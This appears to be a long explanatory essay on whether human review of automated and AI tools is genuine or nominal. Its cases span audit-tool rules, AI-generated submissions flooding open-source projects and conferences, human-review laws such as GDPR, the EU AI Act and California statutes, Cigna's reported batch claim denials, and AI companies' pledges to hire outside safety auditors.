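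The PCAOB's inspectors had already found auditors who didn't properly evaluate the items their tools identified. Williams, in *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities*, also worried that some auditors would avoid such tools, even where they would produce better evidence, because they weren't sure the rules allowed them. A flexible rule makes sense if both risks are real, but it also means two auditors could treat the same flagged items quite differently and both believe they had complied.

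Auditors have to document their procedures, evidence and conclusions. An inspector can therefore read why an auditor dismissed a group of flags, but would have to re-examine some of the entries to check whether the auditor was right.

### When the records match but are wrong

A tool can also examine every entry and flag nothing, for example when the quantity on every invoice matches the shipping records. Commenters asked the PCAOB whether such a result would be enough evidence. The PCAOB said it depends on the circumstances, and that the auditor may also need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders and records of cash received.

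Outside evidence matters because the invoice and the shipping record are not independent. An employee who invents a sale can invent both. Matching a million pairs is little better than matching 59 if the same person could have made up both records. A small sample of payments confirmed by a bank can be stronger evidence than a complete comparison of the company's own files.

Even documents from outside the company often reach the auditor through the company's computer systems, where someone could have changed them. Under the amendments, the auditor must find out where this information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified it or test the controls that should prevent improper changes.

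Neither sampling nor full testing finds a transaction that nobody recorded, such as a supplier's bill that the company left out of its ledger. To find one, the auditor has to look elsewhere, for example at payments made after year-end to see which settled older debts. Software can help read those payments, but only if somebody thinks to look there.

### How firms check their audit tools

An auditor who relies on a tool to search the whole ledger also needs to know how often it misses errors. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), asked the six largest firms how they approve and monitor such tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes their practice as of 2024. All six tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with what they expected. Some lacked a formal written policy, and only two recorded a tool's limitations in the approval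 documents. The other four said they would explain limitations in training or guidance.

The firms did much less after a tool was released. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. When they monitored a tool, they mainly counted how many teams were using it, typically for licensing. Most firms reapproved a tool only after it was changed, and just one required reapproval at least every three years.

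This seems like a serious gap, because a tool can become less accurate without anyone changing it. A model that works well on a retailer's sales may do badly once the retailer starts selling subscriptions. Breast screening programmes can count the cancers that appear after a clear result, but an audit firm that counts only how many people use a tool has no comparable measure.

When the FRC collected its evidence, the firms were using generative AI only in assistive tools such as chatbots, not to assess risks or gather audit evidence. By March 2026, firms were adopting it quickly enough for the FRC to publish guidance on generative AI and AI agents, which it called the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026).

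The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes between bad output, misuse of good output, and audit methods that would break the standards even if the tool worked perfectly. In one example, an auditor tells an AI tool to assess a company's controls one at a time and then combine the results. The tool follows these instructions but may rate the whole system too highly, because nobody asked it to look for a weakness that several controls share. The guidance also warns that an agent's output may be deficient if the person approving its next step shows automation bias. The suggested remedies include human review, but the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) leaves how much is needed to professional judgement.

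Christina Ho, a board member of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, said in November 2025 that the regulator had fallen behind on technology, and she wanted clear principles for how firms should validate and document AI models (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). QC 1000, a new standard for audit firms' quality control, takes effect on 15 December 2026 and includes responsibilities for the technology that firms use (Hagy, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*, 2026). The PCAOB has also created an enforcement unit called "super intelligence" (Bramwell, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, 2026), presumably for cases that involve AI, but punishing a firm for misusing a tool doesn't show other firms how to test theirs.

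### When auditors discount the software

Much of a company's balance sheet consists of estimates, such as how many of a bank's loans will never be repaid. The records contain no correct figure to check these estimates against, so auditors get a second opinion from specialists and, increasingly, from AI systems.

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters if a human or an AI system gives that opinion. According to an earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 170 experienced audit staff evidence that a bank had set aside too little for bad loans and so had overstated its profit. Some participants read that the evidence came from their firm's human specialists, and others that it came from their firm's AI system. The evidence and the description of its accuracy were otherwise the same for both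 groups.

Participants proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI rather than a colleague, particularly if the bank had based its own estimate on relatively objective inputs. In the earlier version, the difference appeared when the bank had applied detailed market data uniformly, but not when it had relied on its loan officers' judgement. This is the reverse of automation bias, because auditors gave the software less weight than a colleague, and they did so when the client's figure looked most solid.

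The label alone changed the size of the correction, which is hard to justify when the evidence is the same. The smaller correction isn't necessarily worse, since nobody knows the true loss in advance. The experiment dates from 2019 or earlier, and auditors who now use AI every day may react differently. A more recent study by two of the same researchers found that auditors' reliance on an AI estimate depends partly on how their firm describes the system's ability to adapt, according to Gies College of Business (2025).

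The same tendency could affect how auditors handle flags. A manager at the client company will often have a tidy explanation for an entry that the software marked as suspicious. Under US standards, an answer from management isn't sufficient evidence on its own, but an auditor who already doubts the software may be too quick to believe the manager's explanation.

### Better audits or different clients?

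A restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published, suggests that the auditor missed something. Among the 36 largest US accounting firms, those that hired more AI specialists in the 2010s later had fewer restatements by their clients. When specialists' share of a firm's staff grew by an extra 0.07 percentage points over three years, the likelihood of a restatement fell by 5%. That increase is only seven people in a firm of 10,000, but the specialists mostly worked in central teams that built tools for the whole firm.

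The difference could also arise without any improvement in auditing. Suppose 5% of low-risk clients and 25% of high-risk clients restate their accounts. A firm with equal numbers of each has a restatement rate of 15%. If it drops some high-risk clients, so that 70% of those remaining are low-risk, its rate falls to 11% even though its audits are no better than before.

Several findings count against this explanation. The link remained after adjusting for clients' size, growth, debt, industry and other characteristics. Clients' own hiring of AI specialists made almost no difference, and neither did growth in the audit firm's general data-analysis skills. The link was also stronger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013, as expected if the tools were improving.

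But no adjustment can account for what the data don't record, such as how honest a client's managers are. For material restatements, the link was also stronger among clients that had joined the audit firm within the past three years. Auditors say they use new technology to attract new clients, which could explain this, or firms may have become choosier about which clients they accepted while they were investing in AI. Better auditing seems the likelier explanation for much of the gain, but these results can't rule out a change in clients.

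Restatements are also an awkward measure because they count only the errors that somebody finds, so a low rate can mean few errors or few discoveries. Serious restatements occurred at a rate of about 3% a year between 2005 and 2024, and just under 30% of them followed a change of auditor in the previous year, according to CAQ (2025). New auditors may have found what their predecessors missed, although companies in trouble may also change auditors more often.

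Newer research summarised by UBC Blogs covers AI adoption by US public companies from 2010 to 2022. Companies that used AI to improve their internal processes paid lower audit fees and reported more reliably. Companies that put AI into their products were more likely to restate their accounts later, but not more likely to have material misstatements. The researchers think auditors watched these companies more closely and so found more errors, in which case the additional restatements would be a sign of better auditing.

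Audit firms that invested in AI later charged lower fees and had smaller staffs, with the losses among junior accountants. Four years after the same 0.07-point increase in AI specialists, junior staff had fallen by about 12%. Junior accountants traditionally learn what a normal ledger looks like by testing entries, so firms may eventually have fewer people who can tell a real error from a false flag.

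Inspection results, unlike restatements, come from a review of the audit itself. The PCAOB records a serious deficiency when it believes that a firm issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The share of inspected Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audits with such a deficiency fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026).

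CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability that the latest fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The post suggests that the regulator has become more lenient, since the government had replaced most of its board and cut its budget, and firms can challenge draft findings in private, but it describes this as speculation. Inspectors were still finding problems at the two smaller firms in the same group, BDO and Grant Thornton, which had rates of 34% and 33%.

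These figures don't show that AI caused the improvement, and the 2025 inspections came too early to test the new rules on flagged items. UK inspectors also reported continued improvement in 2025, especially at the largest firms, but the FRC chooses audits to inspect partly by risk, so its results don't describe the average audit (FRC, 2025).

Audit firms could produce better evidence themselves. They often pilot a new tool on a few audits before releasing it to everyone, but some choose lower-risk audits, which would make almost any tool look good. If they chose the pilot audits at random, they could compare how many misstatements auditors found with and without the tool before the accounts were published, and how many were discovered later.

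## What do reviewers do when AI multiplies the submissions from outside?

An open-source software project lets anyone propose changes to its code, so it lacks the control that an audit firm has over which clients it takes, or that a company has over how fast its own programmers work. Scientific conferences have the same problem, and in both cases most of the reviewers are volunteers. When AI tools make a submission easier to write, the submitter saves time but the reviewer still has to read it.

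### Cheap to send, slow to read

Suppose a bug report takes ten hours to write and half an hour to check. Each hour of writing then creates three minutes of checking for reviewers. If AI cuts the writing to five minutes, one person can create six hours of checking in an hour.

The effort of writing a contribution also used to keep out people who didn't understand the project. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has weakened this filter. The title compares the result to an attack that floods a server with requests. The paper collects complaints from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for mentors, including one that rejecting such contributions "takes more time than just writing the code". Mentors also said they had lost part of the reason for reviewing, and one felt they were doing "free work for robots". Mistakes in AI-written code don't show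 what a newcomer has misunderstood, the way mistakes in the newcomer's own code did.

Most gatekeepers have responded by requiring more effort or money to submit. People gain from submitting if the chance of success times the reward outweighs the effort and money it takes, so a gatekeeper can deter them by reducing the reward or by requiring more of either.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, reduced its reward for reporting security flaws. Its bug bounty, started in 2019, had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or over $1,100 each. According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30 as AI-written reports flooded in. Even at one in 20, a report earned its sender more than $55 on average, so spending a few minutes generating one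 with a chatbot still paid well.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried milder measures before the project ended its bug bounty in January 2026. According to LWN's report on a talk he gave, a form asking people to declare AI use worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People could get around a ban by opening a new account. Public shaming helped somewhat.

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports were no longer a problem by April. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, although nearly every report now involved AI. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when only about 5% were real vulnerabilities. The curl maintainers therefore had about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix, and more reports to reject.

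It's hard to say how much ending the bounty helped, because AI tools were improving at the same time. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects described the same trend. The bounty's end may have driven away people who sent junk for money, but better tools could explain most of the rise in quality.

Making it harder to submit also can't solve the problem of too many good submissions. In July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could rest. In October, it began asking people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. This adds reviewers, but it also gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

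### Bans, labels and closed doors

Few projects ban AI outright. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects and organisations. They found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. About two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and 48.8% required contributors to disclose AI use. Of the 92 separate policy files they tracked, 84 dated from 2026.

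The policies also listed 188 measures against low-quality AI submissions. Nearly half were threats to close pull requests with little or no review, and about a fifth were threats to ban the sender. Some projects have more inventive rules:

- Vitest labels contributions that seem fully automated "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds.
- Kilo Code asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at once.
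- Ghostty puts people who send bad AI-written work on a public list, which other projects can use.
- Docusaurus wants people to discuss significant changes with the team before they submit them.

Vitest's rule requires little work from newcomers or maintainers. A newcomer who cares about the change only has to answer, and the maintainers read nothing until then. But an AI agent could also write the answer.

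Hora and colleagues did not measure whether any of these rules work. Afroz and colleagues studied more than two million pull requests and issues in 294 widely used projects. They used data from before 2025 to predict what would have happened without widespread AI use. The number of pull requests rose, and projects merged a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18% below the prediction.

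That fall could come from worse submissions, stricter rules or tired reviewers. The method also counts anything else that changed in 2025 as an effect of AI. To measure the effect of a rule, researchers could compare projects that adopted it with similar ones that didn't, and count both the hours reviewers saved and the good contributions the projects lost.

### What the STOC rules test

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, made submitting more demanding. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. STOC's two previous editions each received about 800 submissions. Submissions to two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just risen by 50% and 66%, and those to ICLR, a large AI conference, had tripled to 60,000.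 The committee therefore adopted several experimental rules for 2027.

| Rule | What it tests | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Which papers the authors think are their best | A flood of papers from many different authors |
| Authors' names on the submission | Whether the authors will stake their reputation on it | Papers by people with no reputation in the field to lose |
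| Public posting of every submission | Whether the paper is ready for others to see | A polished paper that its authors don't understand |
| A video by an author | Whether at least one author can explain the work | A well-rehearsed script |

The video is the most direct test of understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes with an author visible on screen. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

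Every author has to make a video, but watching is optional, so reviewers spend time on one only when it might help, for example when a paper looks AI-written. The rule therefore puts most of the work back on the submitter.

Questions are harder for authors to prepare for than a recorded talk. The journal TMLR asked authors basic questions about their own papers, such as what a symbol meant or which passage supported a claim in the abstract. Some could not answer, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026).

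The rules did not keep the number of STOC submissions low. The committee had thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules. In November 2026, the public list showed 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, the 99 committee members would have to write or arrange about 50 each, compared with 24 for 800 papers. There may have been even more submissions without the rules, and the rules would still be a partial success if the larger number of papers came from authors who understand their own work. The committee will learn more about whether they do from the videos and talks than from the number of submissions.

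Reviewers still have to check whether proofs are correct, because none of the four rules tests that. STOC lets them use AI to help. Public posting makes this easier, because a reviewer can give a public paper to a chatbot without breaching confidentiality.

### AI comments on reviewers' drafts

AI can also help reviewers write better reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at ICLR 2025 of a tool that commented on reviewers' drafts. The tool looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, but did not suggest new objections to the paper. Five language models worked in sequence to write, merge, check and format the comments, for about 50 cents per review. Reviewers could ignore the comments.

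The researchers randomly assigned about half of 44,831 reviews to the tool, which commented on 18,946 of them. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The 26.6% excludes 3,521 assigned reviews that got no comments, mostly because the tool found nothing to improve. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for the whole assigned group would be 22%, so the tool clearly led to more revisions.

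Whether the reviews got better is less certain. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the writers of all 100 reviews had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that length biases people who judge reviews.

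The effect on decisions was small or absent. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to the tool and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The tool was meant to make reviews clearer, not more or less favourable, so this result doesn't count against it. The experiment didn't measure whether reviewers noticed more mistakes or agreed more often. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another AI conference, two committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and clearer reviews alone may not change that.

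### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers use AI to help write their reviews, beyond asking it for comments. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 used language models this way. That figure predates much better models and a huge rise in submissions, so it probably understates current use. A reviewer who saves an evening by submitting an unchecked AI-written review shifts work onto others, as a careless author does, because the paper's authors may then spend days answering objections that nobody holds.

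Conferences disagree about how reviewers may use AI. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, forbids reviewers to generate reviews with a language model or to delegate their judgement to one. Reviewers who break this rule may have their own submissions rejected without review, which is a strong deterrent for those who are also authors if the organisers can prove the offence. STOC lets reviewers use AI to support their own judgement and asks them to describe in each review how they used it.

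AI can also check a paper before any reviewer sees it. Before the submission deadline for STOC 2026, the conference's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini model that looked for technical mistakes. The STOC 2027 call for papers says the conference is exploring private AI tools for both authors and reviewers. Checking a paper before submission leaves the work to the author, who can fix mistakes most easily.

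Checking drafts with AI may already be making mathematics papers more accurate. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. In his data, 5.95% of 656 papers posted before August 2026 had an error that required reworking a central claim, compared with 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. The share with no counterexample to any claim rose from 36% to 61%.

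The second sample contained only two papers with major errors, so the size of that fall is uncertain. If the authors and the later checker used similar models, those models may have missed the same errors, so the papers may contain more errors than the checker found.

### Who the gates keep out

Stricter limits on outside submissions can keep out people a project needs, because maintainers start out as newcomers. Afroz and colleagues warn that projects that close themselves off to protect their reviewers may slowly run out of reviewers.

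Suppose strangers send a project 200 pull requests a month, and each takes 15 minutes to review. Closing them all unread saves 50 hours a month. But if two of the strangers from each month would have become regular reviewers, each giving five hours a month, the amount of help the project loses grows by ten hours every month. After five months, the monthly loss equals the saving, and after that it exceeds it.

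Only nine of the 188 measures that Hora and colleagues counted explicitly restrict new or outside contributors. One project, PocketBase, lets only existing collaborators open pull requests. Closing suspicious submissions unread probably also affects newcomers most, because they have no track record that might persuade a reviewer to read their work. Some projects instead try to protect learners by forbidding AI on tasks they have marked as easy and supplied with instructions.

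STOC's rules burden different people. A professor who has written one paper with each of seven students can submit only five, so two students may miss the conference. Names on submissions could lead reviewers to favour famous authors, and the video may disadvantage people who speak English less fluently. Authors can request exceptions, but newcomers may be less willing to ask.

### When honesty lowers the chance of acceptance

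Many of the new rules depend on authors being honest about their use of AI. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed disclosure. Kretschmer, for example, discloses that an AI model helped to find and check facts, recall words and compile the bibliography, but wrote none of the text. A reader can learn much more from this than from a ticked box marked "AI used".

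Disclosure can also put honest people at a disadvantage. Most of the programmers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. Suppose a project accepts 60% of contributions that declare no AI use, but only 40% of equally good ones that do. Hiding AI use then improves a contributor's chances, unless the project detects and rejects more than a third of the contributions that hide it. The curl project found that people soon learn which answer to give when asked whether they used AI.

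One remedy is to penalise only concealment. A policy quoted by Hora and colleagues sets no penalty for using AI tools but rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed use. That suspicion can be wrong, and someone who wrote every line by hand cannot easily prove it. AISTATS requires an AI statement in every paper, and STOC suggests one, even when the authors used no AI. Reviewers then can't infer AI use from the presence of a statement, though its content may still influence them.

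The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, instead tell contributors to remove any tag that names an AI as co-author and to take full ownership of every line. This makes it clear who is responsible, but people who later review or study the code can't tell which parts AI wrote.

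## Does a legal duty of human review keep the review real?

A volunteer project can ask contributors to take responsibility for AI-written work, but it has little power over those who don't. Legislators can make human review a legal duty. The main laws in Europe and California specify when a person must be able to step in or decide, but are much vaguer about how well that person must check.

| Law | What it requires | How the check could become nominal |
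|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | With some exceptions, no serious decision about a person by software alone | An employee approves whatever the software recommends |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | The overseer has a stop button but no time to judge when to use it |
| California's SB 1120 | A doctor or other qualified professional must decide whether care is medically necessary | The professional signs without reading the patient's records |
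| California's AB 3030 | Clinics must tell patients when AI wrote a clinical message, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it | The provider glances at the message and sends it |

European courts have made Article 22 harder to avoid. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the scores that SCHUFA, a German agency, gives people for how likely they are to repay a loan. Banks made the final decisions, but the court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court heard the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their role was much more than symbolic. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by involving a person, but a court will only examine what that person did if somebody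 sues.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias.

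The EU has postponed the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the rules start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. No one will therefore know for some time what regulators accept as effective oversight.

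Both California laws took effect in January 2025. Under SB 1120, the professional who decides whether care is necessary must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. This is stricter than requiring a signature, because a professional who never looks at the patient's history can't comply.

### When a review removes a warning

AB 3030 gives clinics a reason to record a review whether or not anyone has read the message carefully. A message written by AI must include a notice saying so and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

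Suppose a clinic sends 200 AI-drafted messages a day. Reading each one carefully for two minutes would take nearly seven hours, but glancing at each for ten seconds would take about half an hour. A glance is hardly the review the law requires, but the clinic's records would look the same. If the clinic also thinks the notice puts patients off, it has two reasons to choose the glance.

A nominal review can leave the patient worse off than no review. A patient who sees the notice knows to be careful, but a patient whose doctor skimmed the message gets no warning and no real check. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, most of the doctors missed each planted error. If those had been real messages in California, the patients would probably have received the errors without any notice.

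The exemption has a sensible purpose. If every message carried the same notice, even those a doctor had corrected line by line, patients would probably learn to ignore it. Legislators could keep the distinction but weaken the incentive by requiring reviewed messages to carry a different notice that discloses the use of AI and names the reviewer.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, signed off on denials in batches. A system called PxDx checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system marked the claim for denial. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that signing off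 on 50 denials took ten seconds.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors.

Processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small bill than to review it properly. That cost protected patients until batch signing made such bills cheap to refuse. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it would otherwise have paid, and to save about $2.4 million.

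Cigna (2023) called the reporting inaccurate and described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. Cigna says it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and reviews them only after the patient has received care. It also says the software matches codes and doesn't use AI. Claims that didn't match went to a doctor for individual review, at most 50 at a time, according to the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

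If Cigna's lists were good, many of the denials may have been correct. But a doctor who sees only the mismatch the software found can't catch the cases where the patient's history justifies the test. Whether the software counts as AI doesn't matter much, because people can approve the output of a simple matching program just as mechanically.

### Does pressing the button count?

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue in March 2025, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they signed the denials. The judge rejected a reading under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director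 pushes the button".

The patients also relied on a Californian law, older than SB 1120, that lets only a qualified health professional deny care as unnecessary. The judge thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. But at this stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and says that its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial.

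The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves, and three of the six original plaintiffs could not show that PxDx had processed their claims. No court has yet decided whether the reviews were real. In August 2026, the two sides proposed to continue arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can cover other patients, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026). A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

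### Do oversight rules protect people or tools?

Laws that require human review may do harm if people can't provide the oversight the laws require. Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" oversight, though none defined it. Green argues that most research shows people are bad at the oversight all three approaches depend on. For example, police in London believed matches from a facial recognition system about three times as often as the matches were correct.

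Green's second objection is that the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a poor tool. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a program's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend, if they also used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the prediction. But if the prediction never changes a sentence, Green points out, there is no reason to use it. If it does change sentences, the court should have examined its quality more closely instead of trusting judges to correct it.

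The evidence from other fields is less bleak. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists with software found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Green concedes that better design could improve human oversight, but says it is unclear by how much. The trial also fits Green's main recommendation, because the researchers tested people and software together instead of assuming that a radiologist's presence made the software safe.

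In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person overseeing it can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's software was driving. News coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had looked down before the crash and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

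The driver made a mistake, but the job was to watch a system that usually worked, which people do badly. Doctors who sign AI-drafted notes could end up in a similar position. When Ontario's auditor found errors in the AI scribes that the province had approved, a minister replied that doctors make the final decisions. That reply shifts responsibility from the people who chose the tools to the doctors who have to catch the tools' mistakes.

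Blame doesn't always fall on the person nearest the failure. Elish gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the resulting lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The Californian patients likewise sued Cigna, not the doctors who had signed the denials.

### What a named reviewer is good for

Even a weak reviewer can be useful to the person affected. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, in a letter signed by one of its medical directors. He suspected that the director had not looked closely at his case, and he appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although he could hardly have had such a record without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical records and found the test justified, and Cigna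 paid.

The right to contest the decision worked in this case mainly because someone independent opened the file. Without that, a person's name on the letter would have achieved little.

The duty of human review also gave the Californian patients grounds to sue. Their remaining claims rest on Cigna's promise that a medical director would decide and on the state law that requires a health professional to do so. If Cigna had promised only that software would compare codes, and the law had allowed it, the same practice would have been much harder to challenge. Elish accepts the underlying point that society can hold people to account in ways it can't with machines.

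Appeals still correct only a small share of mistakes, because the person harmed has to start them. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and patients appealed 5% of those 30,000. Even if every appeal succeeded, 28,500 wrong denials would stand.

### Requiring a person or requiring evidence

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Audit standards and the EU's rules for platforms already require some evidence, since auditors must document their work and platforms must publish figures on their errors.

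Reviewers need not spend more time if the law requires evidence instead of a signature. In the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 denials, independent doctors could have examined a random sample of 400 complete files for 15 minutes each. If they had found 20 wrong denials, the insurer could have estimated, as it could not from the signatures, that roughly 3% to 8% of all the denials were wrong, or between 9,000 and 24,000.

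But a sample doesn't help a patient whose wrongly denied claim isn't in it. That patient needs a person who can reopen the case. Companies can also choose easy test cases or friendly assessors, and a regulator needs enough expertise to notice. The two kinds of rule therefore work best together, with evidence of how often the check fails and a named, independent person to correct individual mistakes.

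SB 1120 partly combines them. It requires a professional to make each decision and insurers to periodically review how their software performs. But the second duty concerns the software, so an insurer could measure its tool's accuracy without testing whether its doctors catch the tool's errors.

### Outside auditors for AI companies

AI companies have agreed to additional checks. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted deadlines under an accord they had signed with the White House in September. Stan (2026) lists five commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

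| What each company has promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that monitors the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards inside the company for these controls | January 2027 |
| An attempt to have independent board members meet and check compliance | January 2027 |

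The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and the auditors have no deadline. The five commitments don't specify what the auditors will examine, whether they can delay a model's release, or whether anyone outside the company will see their findings. Each company will choose its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits, but financial auditors work to public standards and face inspections.

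The deadlines are in a slightly awkward order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to test against. Starting early could be useful if the auditors help make those standards stricter. But a requirement to hire an auditor, like a requirement for a doctor's signature, ensures only that a person is involved. It doesn't require evidence unless the auditor has to test the safety controls and report how often they fail.

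## How can an organisation tell that a check has become a formality?

An auditor who asks whether people really check an AI tool's work usually receives a log of approvals, but an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the item. A low number of objections is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may object rarely either because the tool has earned their trust or because they have become complacent.

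In 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed flagging reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report (2019). The law may treat their decisions as fully automated.

### What ordinary records can show

Each of the usual warning signs has an innocent explanation.

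| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves almost everything | Nobody is reading | The work is good, or an earlier check removed the faults |
| Reviews are very short | The reviewer has no time to read | The items are simple, or the reviewer knows them well |
| The reviewer writes few comments | The reviewer noticed nothing | There was nothing to object to, or they discussed it in person |
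| The reviewer approves many items in a row | Approval has become a habit | Faults are rare |
| The reviewer almost never overrides the machine | The reviewer defers to it | The machine is almost always right |
| More faults surface later | The reviewer is missing more | Volume has grown, or people report faults more readily |

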